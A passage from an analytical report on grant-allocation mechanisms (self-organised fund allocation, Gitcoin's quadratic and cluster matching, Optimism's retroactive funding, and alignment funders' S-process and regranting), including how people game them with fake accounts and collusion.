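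Encouraging narrow losers to apply again addresses the best-supported cause of the gap. Bol and colleagues suggest telling them how close they came, which costs almost nothing. The Canadian Institutes of Health Research goes further and gives bridge grants to some highly ranked applicants who miss out. The six-funder study found that early winners had a smaller advantage there than at most of the other funders, and it suggests the bridge grants as a possible reason. Nobody has separated the effect of these grants from the other differences between the funders.

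## Self-organised fund allocation: scientists passing grants to one another

Applicants who narrowly miss a grant often stop applying, which widens the gap between them and the winners. Johan Bollen, a computer scientist at Indiana University, has proposed a system without applications. Every eligible scientist would receive the same base sum each year and have to give a fixed share of everything they received to other scientists. He and his colleagues call it self-organised fund allocation, or SOFA.

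*Collective allocation of science funding* (Bollen, Crandall and colleagues, 2013) sets the base at $100,000, roughly the 2010 budget of the US National Science Foundation divided by the number of senior researchers it supported. If the fixed share is half, a scientist who gets the base plus $200,000 from colleagues gives away $150,000 and spends the other $150,000 on her own research. Once a year she enters names and amounts on a website, which Bollen and colleagues expected to take a few minutes.

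The main attraction of self-organised allocation is that it saves time. CPB's *Selecteren voor kwaliteit* (2018), a policy brief from the Dutch government's economists, cites an estimate that awarding €40 million in grants to recent PhDs took €9.5 million worth of people's time. Writing the proposals seems to account for most of that time.

### How the money settles

Let B be the base sum, F the share that everyone must pass on, and A(i, t) the total that scientist i receives in year t. O(j, i, t) is what scientist j gives to scientist i in year t. Two rules define the system:

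A(i, t) = B + Σⱼ O(j, i, t − 1)

Σⱼ O(i, j, t) = F × A(i, t)

Each person receives the base plus last year's gifts from others, then gives away a share F of the total.

Suppose there are three scientists, B is $100,000 and F is 0.5. Ana divides her gift equally between Boris and Clara. Boris gives all of his to Ana, and Clara divides hers equally between Ana and Boris.

| Thousands of dollars | Ana | Boris | Clara |
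|---|---|---|---|
| Received in year 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Received in year 2 | 175 | 150 | 125 |
| Received in year 3 | 206 | 175 | 144 |
| Received each year once totals settle | 240 | 200 | 160 |
| Left to spend on research | 120 | 100 | 80 |

In year 2, Ana gets her base plus $50,000 from Boris and $25,000 from Clara. The settled totals add up to $600,000, twice the $300,000 the funder pays in each year, because they include the same money again each time it changes hands. The amounts left for research add up to $300,000. In practice people would change their minds from year to year, so the totals would keep moving.

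A scientist who receives no gifts must still pass on half her guaranteed base, so she can spend only $50,000. Lowering F would let her keep more but would also give everyone's opinions less influence. The three scientists would end up with $109,000, $100,000 and $91,000 to spend if F were 0.2, and $129,000, $100,000 and $71,000 if it were 0.8.

### Everyone as a seed

Dividing each person's total by the sum of all the totals turns the two rules into EigenTrust's formula with a restart probability of 1 − F. The base sum has the same effect as EigenTrust's seeds, except that everyone on the list is an equally weighted seed. At F = 0.5, a dollar changes hands once on average before somebody spends it, compared with nearly six times at PageRank's usual setting.

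Giving every scientist the same base sum removes the need to choose seeds, so there is no small group of seeds to lobby or corrupt. It also protects unfashionable groups. If 40 theorists give only to one another and nobody else supports them, they can still spend a total of 40 base sums each year. Under EigenTrust, they would get nothing if all the seeds were outside their group.

Forty weak researchers who did the same would be equally safe. They would average $100,000 each to spend, twice as much as an honest newcomer who gives to the best people she can find and receives nothing back. The basic rules also reward people for giving only within a closed circle when a gift arrives from outside, because the circle keeps all of it, while someone who gives to outsiders passes half of it on.

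Fake identities are more valuable under SOFA than under EigenTrust, where an account that nobody endorses scores zero. If Boris gets an invented scientist onto the list, he gains another $100,000 a year, half to spend under the invented name and half to pass to his own account. The list of eligible people is therefore the main defence. Bollen and colleagues suggest admitting people who hold an academic post or have published recently. Requiring a post would exclude independent alignment researchers, and requiring publications would give people a reason to produce papers just to qualify.

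### A simulation with citations

Nobody knew whom scientists would choose to fund, so Bollen and colleagues used citations as a proxy. From a database of 37 million papers, they selected 867,872 authors who had published at least one paper in each of five years between 2000 and 2010. Each simulated scientist received $100,000 a year and gave half of their total funding to people they had recently cited, in proportion to the citations. The researchers compared the results with actual grants from the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health.

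With F at about 0.5, the simulated funding was distributed about as unequally as the real grants, with large sums for a few people and little for most. This is weak evidence for the system, because changing F changes the degree of inequality, and 0.5 is the value that matches the real grants.

Comparing individuals is more informative. Bollen and colleagues matched 65,610 names and found a correlation of 0.27 between simulated and actual funding, or 0.30 when they compared ranks. They concluded that SOFA would produce individual funding levels "highly similar" to real ones. That is too strong, since a correlation of 0.27 means the simulation accounted for only about 7 per cent of the variation in real funding. Imperfect data may have hidden some of the agreement. For example, the grant records listed only the lead investigator, and the researchers could not trace about 30 per cent of the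 references.

Even if the simulation matched real grants perfectly, that would not show that SOFA allocates money well. Real grants partly reflect earlier grants, as the Dutch competition for young scientists showed, and citations also favour established scientists. Grants pay for research that other scientists then cite, so the simulation may partly reflect the effects of those grants.

The proposers' criticism of peer review also makes it a strange standard to aim for. *Rethinking Resource Allocation in Science* (Bollen, Carpenter and colleagues, 2019) cites an analysis of 102,740 funded grants that found almost no relationship between reviewers' scores and later scientific output. If reviewers are that poor at choosing, copying their choices would save time but would not fund better research. In *An efficient system to fund science*, Bollen, Crandall and colleagues acknowledge that SOFA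 need not reproduce existing grants. They think real donations could well produce a different and possibly fairer distribution, but accept that a simulation using citations cannot settle this.

### Rules against favouritism

The proposal would bar scientists from giving money to themselves, their advisers and students, close collaborators, co-authors or anyone at their own institution. Software could find most of these links in publication databases and block the gifts automatically. The simulation blocked only gifts to oneself, so it did not test how money would move under the full rules.

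The exclusions would stop the simplest forms of favouritism, but they would also discard some of the best information. Under SOFA, Boris could not support Clara because he supervised her, so she would depend on people who knew her only from her papers or talks. In a small field where many people have worked together, few competent donors might be left. Marten Scheffer, a Dutch ecologist who became SOFA's leading advocate, acknowledged this difficulty in a *Science* news story that Ciencia en Canoa (2017) reposted.

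Three people who have never worked together could still pass money to one another in a circle. In 2019, Bollen and colleagues proposed that software should look for such loops and that funders should penalise them. A funder running SOFA would have a record of every gift, which is more than researchers looking for citation cartels usually have, but a loop alone would not prove cheating.

Donations would be confidential, which protects donors from pressure and makes gifts harder to sell, because a buyer who sees only his total cannot easily check whether the seller donated. CPB instead suggests that openness about who funded whom might limit cronyism and the sale of nominations. Publishing the gifts would let outsiders spot favours, but it would also let a powerful professor see which colleagues had left him out. A funder could keep the records private and have independent auditors examine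 them, though a scientist who received nothing would then get no explanation.

One version of the scheme has two rounds of giving each year, with everyone's totals published in between. This would speed up convergence but undermine one of the main arguments for SOFA. Bollen and colleagues say that crowds can outperform small groups of experts if their members are diverse and decide independently. Scientists who had just seen the totals would no longer decide independently, and many might give to people who were already ahead.

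The scheme has no fixed cap on how much one person can receive. Its proposers would limit concentration mainly by lowering F. They also suggest letting scientists save part of their money, which would soften sudden changes. To correct a measured bias against women, a funder could raise every woman's funding by a fixed percentage. Donors who did not want to pick individuals could, for example, divide their gift equally among all scientists under 30.

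### Objections and replies

Dutch scientists who discussed the idea at a 2017 workshop worried that competing for donations could become as expensive and time-consuming as an election campaign. Bollen and colleagues concede that SOFA could reward "salesmanship" over careful thought, but they also see a benefit in giving scientists a reason to explain their work clearly and share their results. Both effects are likely, since the same talk can inform colleagues and advertise the speaker.

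The promised savings depend on how donors choose. CPB points out that reading other people's work takes time, even if nobody counts it as part of awarding grants. If donors spend only a few minutes, they will probably give to people they have already heard of. If they read widely before deciding, they will be doing much of the work of peer review. SOFA would still save the time that scientists now spend writing proposals.

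A gift would not show why a scientist made it. Marginal Revolution's *Crowdfunding science, from other scientists* (2018) quotes Bollen's examples of possible reasons, ranging from admiring a paper to expecting useful data. A scientist who maintains a popular data set might therefore attract more money than one with a promising but obscure theory. EigenKarma's upvotes were similarly ambiguous.

CPB also warns that young researchers without a reputation might get few donations. The proposers reply that newcomers would receive the base sum without applying, and that funders could let them keep more of it. The guaranteed sum is an advantage over a grant round in which most applicants get nothing. But dividing the budget among everyone may leave each newcomer with too little to hire anyone or buy equipment.

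Fields also differ in what their research costs, but if scientists gave only within their own fields, each field would receive money in proportion to its number of scientists. CPB thinks donors may well favour people in their own area. Bollen and colleagues suggest giving fields separate budgets, varying the base sum, and paying for expensive equipment through ordinary grants. These changes could solve the problem, but funding agencies would then have to decide how much each field deserved, and scientists would decide only how to divide the money within each field.

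Without proposals, there would also be no plan against which to judge a scientist's use of the money. CPB worries that ordinary Dutch grants already require too little reporting. Bollen and colleagues would rather judge people on their overall record, and they cite a comparison in which funding people instead of projects produced more high-quality work. Under SOFA, someone who wasted money might receive fewer gifts the next year if donors found out, but in alignment research that correction could take years.

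### Dutch interest in a trial

Scheffer, of Wageningen University, promoted SOFA in the Netherlands even though he was among the minority of researchers who did well under the existing system (Resource, 2015). The idea reached parliament in June 2016, when Bruins (2016), in *Motie van het lid Bruins*, asked the government to encourage experiments with new ways of assessing research before funding it. He suggested that NWO, the main Dutch research funder, could run one in 2017.

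The motion did not mention SOFA, although Bruins had pointed to it as an example, according to *Research funding may be allocated differently* (Kleis, 2016). The official record of the debate (Tweede Kamer, *Wetenschapsbeleid*, 2016) shows that the responsible minister, State Secretary Dekker, accepted the motion without a vote but warned against playing around with large sums of money. Later reports that parliament had asked for a SOFA pilot therefore overstated what the government had agreed to.

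NWO was reluctant. Its president, Stan Gielen, told the 2017 workshop that the education ministry controlled the money Bruins had in mind and that a trial should not reduce existing funding. Scheffer said he understood the reluctance, since a universal version of SOFA would make the agency redundant.

NWO chose to reduce the number of applications instead. Erasmus Magazine's *NWO takes measures against high volume of applications* reports that universities would have to select their own candidates first, which NWO hoped would raise the success rate from one in seven to one in four. CPB recommended experiments in 2018, but it highlighted removing deadlines, selecting in stages and monitoring projects after the award, and discussed SOFA only briefly as an alternative model.

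A committee of the Dutch academy of sciences, KNAW, proposed a scheme closer to the first half of SOFA, according to Erasmus Magazine's *KNAW*. Academics with permanent university posts would receive working capital without having to pass any of it on. This would avoid campaigning and favour-trading, but it would not direct more money to better researchers, and people without permanent posts would get nothing.

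In 2019 Bollen and colleagues still hoped that a Dutch trial might begin soon, but *Snowmass '21 Community Engagement Frontier 6* (2022), a report by American physicists, described it as only a proposal. No funder appears to have run SOFA by late 2026, so there are no results on whom scientists would support, how often they would trade favours, or whether the research would be better.

### When applicants judge one another

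The closest real test took place in 2024, when the Volkswagen Foundation, a private German funder, had applicants review and score one another's proposals, though they did not pass on money. Butters, Benson Marshall and colleagues (2026) evaluated the trial in *Applicants as reviewers*. All 140 proposals in a humanities and social sciences programme also went through the foundation's usual process, in which staff made a shortlist and a panel of eight experts chose from it.

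The 323 applicants and co-applicants reviewed four or five proposals each, so every proposal received about ten reviews. Software avoided giving reviewers proposals from their own institution. The foundation removed the highest and lowest scores for each proposal and averaged the rest, which limited how much one friend or rival could change the result.

The applicants selected ten proposals and the panel selected eleven, but only three were on both lists. Random choice would have produced an overlap of about 0.8 proposals, so the two groups agreed more often than expected by chance but disagreed about most of the winners. Nobody can yet tell which group chose better, because the projects are too few and too recent.

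The applicants' decisions also depended heavily on who happened to review which proposal. When Butters and colleagues redrew the reviews at random 500 times, on average only 5.5 of the ten winners kept their places. Differences between reviewers accounted for 20 per cent of the variation in scores, and differences between proposals for 9 per cent. SOFA would let more people contribute to each decision, which could reduce the role of luck. But its donors would choose whom to consider, so most might never look at an unknown scientist's work, whereas the foundation's software assigned every applicant about ten reviewers.

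Applicants who review their competitors can improve their own chances by giving harsh scores. SOFA would remove most of that temptation, because donors could not give anyone a low score and would have to give the money away. They would still have a reason to favour people likely to fund them in return.

Butters and colleagues report that UK Research and Innovation, the main British public funder, made decisions on early-career AI fellowships 53 to 65 per cent faster in a trial where applicants reviewed one another's proposals. The US National Science Foundation also found this method more efficient, but its trial gave reviewers bonus points, which raised concerns that they would favour the consensus. A SOFA funder that rewarded donors for backing eventual winners would risk the same problem.

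## Optimism and Gitcoin: votes and trust scores that pay out money

SOFA remains untested, but two cryptocurrency programmes have let groups of people decide who gets paid. Both fund software that anyone may use, mostly tools for Ethereum, a public network that records payments and runs programs. Developers can't easily charge for such software, so many rely on grants. On Gitcoin, users donate to projects, and their donations determine how Gitcoin divides a larger pool of money. Optimism, which runs networks built on Ethereum, asked a panel of voters to distribute OP tokens, its own digital currency.

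Gitcoin has given $69 million to about 4,000 projects, according to *TEMP CHECK*, an August 2026 forum post by its founder, Kevin Owocki. Optimism distributed more than $100 million in its first four rounds, as Briman, Talmon and colleagues report in *A Social Choice Analysis of Optimism's Retroactive Project Funding* (2025). But Optimism suspended its programme in January 2026, and Owocki wrote that Gitcoin's market had "almost completely evaporated".

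### Quadratic funding

Gitcoin's method comes from Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl, who proposed it in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (2018). If cᵢ is the amount that donor i gives to a project, then

project's total = (Σᵢ √cᵢ)²

If 100 donors give $1 each, the project receives 100², or $10,000, of which $9,900 comes from the matching pool. If one donor gives $100, the pool adds nothing. Many small gifts count as evidence that many people benefit from a project. The formula provably funds a project at the best level for everyone if donors act independently and care only about their own benefit.

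Gitcoin can't afford $9,900 for every $100 donated, so it scales all the matches down to fit a pool that usually holds $50,000 to $200,000. It also vets projects in advance, and most rounds cap the share that one project can take. The matching formula limits the influence of wealthy supporters. Before scaling, four donors who give $5,000 each attract $60,000 in matching money, while 2,000 donors who give the same total in $10 donations attract almost $40 million.

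The same feature makes fake identities profitable. Someone who splits a gift of c equally among n accounts raises the project's total from c to nc, before scaling. One person who gives $100 through 100 accounts looks exactly like 100 donors giving $1 each. Every new account counts in full as soon as it donates, unlike an unendorsed account in EigenTrust.

Charging for each identity deters people from creating extra ones only if the charge is large compared with the prize. *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (Mazorra Roig and Della Penna, 2023) gives an example in which each identity costs 0.1 and all identities share a prize of 10 equally. If there are three other identities, a player makes 2.4 on average with one identity and 3.8 with two. The profit keeps rising up to the fourteenth identity. The charge would have to exceed 1.5, or 15 per cent of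 the prize, to make a second identity unprofitable.

Real people can exploit the formula too. Suppose Boris and Clara each have $100 and their own project, and they agree to each give $50 to each project. Each project then receives (2√50)², or $200, so both double their money. If Clara breaks the deal and gives Boris nothing, he gets back only $50 of his $100. That risk would discourage such deals in a single round, but *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (2020) shows that repeated rounds can sustain them, because Boris can refuse to support Clara next time.

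### What Gitcoin found

Gitcoin noticed the first signs of automated attacks in Round 9, in which users made 168,000 donations worth $1.38 million. According to a Gitcoin analysis, suspicious donors sent half of their donations to Gitcoin's own grant, apparently to look legitimate. The malicious peers in EigenTrust's simulations disguised themselves in the same way. According to the same Gitcoin analysis, an attack loses money once transaction fees and donations to honest projects exceed the matching funds it attracts.

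From then on, Gitcoin used an algorithm to flag suspicious accounts and paid people to check some of them. In Round 12, in late 2021, it flagged 27.9 per cent of users, who had made 21.7 per cent of contributions, according to Bernardineli's *Sybil Report on Gitcoin Grants Rounds 12* (2021). He estimated that fake accounts were 2.6 times as common as in Round 11, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 5.1. In Round 14 the figures rose to 35.8 per cent of users and 26.9 per cent of contributions, according to Gitcoin's *GR14 Governance Brief*.

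These figures measure suspected fraud and probably overstate actual fraud. Gitcoin reported a "flagging efficiency" of 170 per cent in Round 12, meaning the system flagged 170 accounts for every 100 that human checkers would have flagged. By the human checkers' standard, about 16 per cent of users were fake. In Round 14, Gitcoin acknowledged that the algorithm had been "fairly aggressive" and that some of the people it flagged were just new. Many of these new users hoped to qualify for an airdrop, a free handout of tokens to a project's early supporters. They could regain their influence by building up a longer history on the site, but the round might be over by then.

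Gitcoin also estimated a "fraud tax", the amount of matching money that would go to different projects if it ignored suspected fake donors. In Round 11, the estimate was $5,787, or 0.61 per cent of the pool. In Round 9, Gitcoin had flagged more accounts than its staff could review, so it covered the fraud tax itself and no project received less than it expected. That protected honest projects from false accusations, but it also let cheats keep their gains. In Round 12, 25 people made 6,000 account evaluations for $26,350, more than four times the estimated fraud tax in Round 11.

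By Round 15, Gitcoin was trying to prevent fraud as well as detect it. Donors could earn a "trust bonus" in the matching calculation by using Gitcoin Passport to link social media accounts and other evidence that they were real people. Gitcoin then removed any donors it still considered fake from the calculation. Passport made fake accounts more expensive, but *Cryptoeconomics and Tokenomics as Economics* (2024) points out that people can collude even if each has only one account. Gitcoin's *GR15 Fraud Report* asked for clearer rules on favours for donors, such as special roles in a project's chat group.

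A post on an Ethereum research forum, *Wash-building in contribution protocols is not a Sybil problem*, describes the remaining problem as fake value. Real people build on and endorse one another's worthless work, so identity checks don't catch this.

### A popularity contest

For *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (2025), Miller, Weyl and Kanich interviewed eight volunteers who had managed Gitcoin rounds. Six said that quadratic funding favoured the most popular projects too much, and several called it a popularity contest. One said that some teams were better at marketing than at building. Another said that donors had no time to read every description, so they gave to projects whose names they remembered. This manager thought the problem partly corrected itself, because a team that promoted itself loudly but delivered nothing would lose support after a round or two.

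Weyl had helped invent quadratic funding, which originally assumed that donors care only about their own benefit. The new paper proves that if donors also care about one another's benefit, the formula gives their project too much. When the pool is fixed, the excess comes from other projects. A large group of friends can therefore take funding from a smaller group that would benefit more, without any fraud.

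### Discounting similar donors

An earlier correction reduced the matching funds for pairs of donors who often supported the same projects. *Three Fundamental Problems in Ethereum Public Goods Funding* credits it with cutting the dominance of leading projects by 20 to 30 per cent. In late 2023, Gitcoin introduced a stronger rule that Miller and colleagues had designed, known on the platform as cluster matching. The rule applies to groups of donors instead of individuals, and Gitcoin treats everyone who gave to the same project as a group.

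To calculate Clara's match, the program compares every pair of other projects, such as A and B:

1. It adds up the gifts to Clara from people who supported A but not B. It multiplies each gift by the share of that donor's total donations that went to A.
2. It does the same for people who supported B but not A.
3. It multiplies the two sums and takes the square root.

The program adds the results for all pairs, counting each pair in both orders. If four donors each give $1 to Clara and $1 to one other project, each gift to Clara has a weight of 0.5.

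| Where Clara's donors gave their other dollar | Match under the plain formula | Match under cluster matching |
|---|---|---|
| All four to A | $12 | $0 |
| Two to A and two to B | $12 | $2 |
| Each to a different project | $12 | $6 |

These amounts are before scaling, so Clara's final match depends on how her figure compares with those of other projects. Cluster matching gives her more when people who otherwise disagree support her. A donor who gives only to Clara adds nothing to her match, which rules out the simplest way to use fake accounts. But an attacker with four accounts could still get the full $6 by having each account also give a dollar to a different honest project.

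The rule can also penalise good judgement. If four careful donors independently choose the same three excellent projects, their donations add nothing to the matching funds for any of those projects. One round manager complained that this had happened.

All eight managers still thought cluster matching distributed money better than the plain formula, although half worried that it gave people less reason to take part. Gitcoin facilitated 38 rounds after introducing cluster matching. Of these, 32 used it, either alone or blended with the plain formula, and paid out about $4 million. This shows that organisers liked the rule, but Miller and colleagues did not test whether the projects it funded produced better software.

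Quadratic funding had a smaller role in Gitcoin's next big programme, GG24, which began in October 2025. According to Gitcoin, only $300,000 of the roughly $1.8 million available went into quadratic pools. In those pools, 1,286 donors gave $36,657 to 78 projects, so each donated dollar was matched with about eight dollars. Another part of GG24, for privacy software, used encrypted votes, which are hard to buy for the same reason that SOFA's confidential gifts are.

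### Paying for results already delivered

Optimism used retroactive funding, which pays people for work they have already finished. Voters judge how useful a project has been, so they don't have to predict whether it will succeed. Optimism gave the vote to badgeholders, a limited group of people with a reputation in its community. Each badgeholder had one vote, however many tokens they owned, and had to follow rules on conflicts of interest.

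Even judging finished work took a lot of time. In Round 4, 108 badgeholders divided 8 million OP tokens among 229 projects. A badgeholder who spent 15 minutes reading about each project would have needed 57 hours. In earlier rounds, voters also had to work out what each project had already earned and subtract it from their estimate of its impact, according to Optimism's *Ratification of Round 4 Profit Definition*. Optimism later tried asking voters to choose the criteria for measuring impact instead of judging projects one by one. By its seventh governance season, it was asking them to approve the scope and budget of a whole funding programme, according to its *Retro Funding*.

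Optimism also changed its voting rule after each round. Briman and colleagues, together with *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025), identify weaknesses in all four versions.

| Round | How votes became money | A weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Add the square roots of the tokens each voter assigned | Two voters who split their tokens between their favourite projects raise the score of each by 41% |
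| 2 | Take the average | Voters gain by exaggerating |
| 3 | Take the median of votes above zero, with minimum levels of support | A project just below a minimum gets nothing |
| 4 | Take the median, with a cap and a minimum award | A minority's favourite project can get nothing |

Suppose Boris wants Clara to get 75 per cent of the money and Dev 25 per cent, while Ana wants Dev to get everything. If both vote honestly, Clara gets the average of their votes, 37.5 per cent. If Boris instead votes to give her all of it, she gets 50 per cent, which is closer to the 75 per cent he wants.

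A median, the middle value when votes are in order, is harder to shift by exaggerating than an average, but it can leave minority preferences unfunded. If two voters give everything to AI control research and a third gives everything to theory, theory gets a third of the money under the average and nothing under the median. This would be a serious drawback for an alignment funder worried about insularity.

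Briman and colleagues simulated attacks using data from Round 4. They recommend a more elaborate method based on medians, which was the hardest to manipulate, though often only modestly harder than Optimism's own medians. In their artificial data, the square-root and average rules came closer than the recommended method to the allocation that the simulation treated as correct.

The evidence on insider advantage is weaker. Badgeholders got their positions through their reputation in the community they were funding, and large awards in Round 4 went to well-known organisations, including Gitcoin itself. Those awards may have been deserved, since Briman and colleagues attribute them to visible impact. Their simulations measure how easily voters could manipulate the result, but not how often badgeholders favoured friends or made deals before voting.

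In January 2026, Optimism announced in *Season 9* that it would stop retroactive funding for at least 12 months and might put the roughly 775 million OP tokens set aside for it to other uses. It wanted to concentrate on its own software and business customers, and it also said that coordinating many separate teams had led to a loss of shared context. In June it indefinitely closed the chamber that represented users and app developers because participation was "low and decreasing", according to *Governance Update #12*.

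In a reply to Optimism's *Guide to Season 9* (2026), GFX Labs, a participant in its governance, blamed Optimism rather than the community for harming a separate grant programme by repeatedly changing its goals. It said that in 2024 the definition of who could apply for 12 million OP had changed while applications were under way. GFX Labs still supported the pause in retroactive funding. A trust graph would not have fixed unstable goals, because endorsers need to know what they are judging.

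### A trust graph with five seeds

Gitcoin is now building a trust graph to decide who controls votes. Many holders of its voting token, GTC, have delegated their votes to Owocki, and he wants to pass them on. In *Trust graphs and transitionary stewards* (2026), he proposed starting with about five people of his choice. They would endorse others, who could then endorse more people. Each night a program would recalculate everyone's trust score and divide the votes delegated to Owocki according to those scores. People who became inactive would gradually lose influence.

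This design resembles EigenTrust, but its output is voting power over an organisation with about $6.8 million for operations and a separate $10 million for matching donations. Owocki expected the graph to control a meaningful share of his delegated votes by the end of 2026. He wanted it to be able to outvote him by July 2027, and wanted newcomers to be able to join without his permission by then. There are no results yet on whether the graph chooses good voters.

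The plan risks entrenchment. A July forum post on the design, also called *TEMP CHECK*, suggests using old forum posts, grant records and Owocki's own archives to find out who has "clout at gitcoin right now", and those people would start ahead. The post lists the legitimacy of the first seeds as an open question. It also says that Owocki could take back the delegated votes at any time, which would limit the damage from a bad graph but leave him in control.

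When a reader asked what would stop fake accounts and cliques, Owocki answered that fake accounts (Sybil attacks) were not a threat because a new identity brought no bonus. That depends on the scoring formula, and in Traupman's tests of EigenTrust, fake accounts more than doubled an attacker's score. Owocki thought cliques could wait until Gitcoin had a product people wanted. He recalled that its stewards had worked for years to guard against cartels while it spent $25 million on a product almost nobody wanted. Waiting may be sensible for a struggling company, but a grant programme has money to give away from the first day, so it can't postpone dealing with cliques.

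### Lessons for a smaller field

Gitcoin's experience suggests that an alignment funder should expect gaming as soon as endorsements affect payments. Most of the attacks that Gitcoin measured relied on anonymous accounts among tens of thousands of users. Alignment is a smaller field, so checking applicants and endorsers by name would stop these attacks. A funder would also have too few past cases to train a flagging algorithm. Trading favours would remain a problem, especially in annual rounds, where the same researchers can repay one another the next year.

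Giving similar supporters less weight would also make sense in alignment, and a funder could do it more accurately than Gitcoin. Gitcoin knew little about its donors and had to infer their ties from where they gave money. A funder can ask endorsers who employs them, who supervised them and whom they have written papers with. Five endorsements from one laboratory could then count for less than five from separate laboratories, while strangers who independently admired the same proposal would keep their full weight. But researchers who often disagree with their colleagues would unfairly lose some influence.

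Retroactive funding would be harder to transfer to alignment research. Programmers can see within months whether others use a tool, but alignment researchers may disagree for years about whether a paper helped. Someone without savings or an employer also can't work for a year in the hope of a reward. Retroactive funding could supplement ordinary grants, but on its own it would favour people who could already afford to do the research.

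## How alignment funders delegate judgement now

Gitcoin and Optimism used formulas to turn many people's donations or votes into payments, but alignment funders mostly rely on individuals they choose. Some employ full-time grantmakers. Others ask outside experts to rate applicants, or give those experts money to distribute.

The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest, estimates how much the main funders give. Many of its figures are best guesses, and it counts some money twice because funders sometimes give through one another.

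| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 | 70 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 | 13 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | 2 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | 8 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 | 8 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 20 | 2 |
| Manifund | 6 | 6 | 1 |

Together, these funders expected to give more than three times as much in 2026 as in 2025. Coefficient's staff find most of their grants through their own research rather than applications, so an unknown researcher first has to get their attention. The Survival and Flourishing Fund and Manifund give far less, but their methods are closer to a trust graph because people outside their staff choose many of the grants.

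### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes its method, the S-process, which is short for "Simulation Process". It works in five steps:

1. Each recommender, an outside evaluator, states how much good each further dollar would do for each applicant.
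2. Tallinn states how much he values letting each recommender direct each further dollar.
3. A program combines these figures and simulates who would get what.
4. The recommenders discuss the results and revise their figures. They vote on which topics to discuss.
5. Tallinn can adjust the final amounts.

Suppose Boris, one of six recommenders, has $80,000 to direct. He thinks Clara's first dollar would do 10 units of good, and that the value of each further dollar falls steadily to zero at $100,000. He thinks an established laboratory's first dollar would do 5 units, with the value also falling steadily to zero at $100,000. If we ignore what the other recommenders give, the best division is $60,000 for Clara and $20,000 for the laboratory, because another dollar would then do 4 units of good in either place.

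Clara gets her $60,000 even if the other five recommenders see no value in her work. If the program averaged all six opinions, her first dollar would be worth only 1.7 units, and she would lose to any project that everyone rated at 2. The fund designed the S-process to favour projects that at least one recommender is excited about. An EigenTrust score adds up endorsements from everyone, so a person with one enthusiastic supporter can rank below someone six people mildly like.

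In 2025, twelve recommenders worked in three tracks, and the fund recommended $34.33 million in grants. Of the 88 grants it listed, 30 came entirely from one track. PIBBSS, an organisation that supports alignment research, got $12,000 from the six recommenders on the Main Track and $1,002,000 from the three on the Freedom Track, which focuses on liberty and the dangers of concentrated power. If the fund had averaged the recommenders' judgements or taken a majority vote, PIBBSS would probably have received much less.

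A drawback of backing enthusiasm is that the most enthusiastic recommender may just have overestimated the project. The fund let a simulated recommender, which averaged everyone's figures, direct about a tenth of the money. Nobody has shown whether its choices turned out better or worse than the real recommenders'.

The results also depend heavily on how much the funder trusts each recommender. The Freedom Track's three recommenders directed $13.99 million, although the fund had expected that track to distribute $2 million to $4 million. Tallinn's values for deferring to each recommender play the same role as seed weights in a trust graph, so a funder who adopted a trust graph would also have to decide how much to trust each seed.

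An application to the Survival and Flourishing Fund almost always has to win over another person before the recommenders see it. The fund's *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* says that over 95 per cent of applications evaluated in past rounds had received a Speculation Grant. Individuals with their own budgets make these grants, and receiving one guarantees a place in the round, so an unknown applicant has to convince only one of them to get in. Most organisations get this money within a month of approval, while a full round takes six to eight months.

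For 2026, the fund planned to distribute $14 million to $28 million through twelve recommenders, plus $6 million to $12 million for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. Lightcone Commons, a new funder, uses the same S-process but aims to run four shorter rounds a year.

### Regranting

In regranting, a donor gives a budget to a regrantor, who decides which projects to fund. Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting* describes the donors as less involved in AI safety, and the regrantors as having expertise, good track records and wide networks. In 2025, 13 regrantors gave away $2 million, according to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*. Manifund hoped to raise $5 million for 2026 and suggested starting budgets of $200,000 for 15 regrantors with a good record and $50,000 for 20 others.

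Regrantors make small grants. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 331 grants by mid-2026, worth $5.1 million in total. They average about $15,000, compared with about $390,000 in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round. A regrantor can therefore support people who are not ready to run an organisation. In 2023, Joel Becker paid $7,200 for five weeks of work by Rob Long, an expert on AI consciousness who was unsure whether to ask for support. Long later founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million.

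Some donors ask why they should rely on part-time grantmakers when foundations employ full-time ones. Manifund replies that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional's last $100,000, because everyone knows of a few good opportunities that others have missed. This is plausible, but it also implies that a regrantor's choices will get worse as their budget grows, so it is a stronger argument for giving small budgets to many people than for giving large budgets to a few. Small budgets also limit how much one careless person can waste, just as Advogato's capacities limited the harm one careless member could do.

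Manifund's main evidence of success is Timaeus, a research group that four regrantors helped start with $143,000 in 2023. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, which received Coefficient's $160 million grant. Manifund values the early grant at $7.6 million by treating it like an investment in a company. That is more than the whole regranting programme had given away.

That figure is weak evidence of good judgement. It measures how much a later funder was willing to give, not whether the research reduced risk, and Manifund picked the example from hundreds of grants because it had gone well. Manifund also says that public comments by two of the regrantors probably helped Timaeus raise money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Some of Timaeus's later success may therefore have come from the endorsements, as in the Matthew effect.

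Manifund publishes each regrantor's name, choices and reasons, so outsiders can see when regrantors rely on other people's judgement. Thomas Larsen gave $40,000 to one project after several people he trusted recommended it. Becker gave $150,000 to Lyptus Research, a new group in Sydney, and wrote that his colleagues had heavily influenced his opinion of it.

Seven of the eight projects that received the most funding in the 2025 cycle had more than one regrantor. Later regrantors could read what earlier ones had written, so their agreement may not have been independent. A trust graph built from these grants would need to record who had seen whose comments, or it would count the same opinion several times.

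### A fund run by one person

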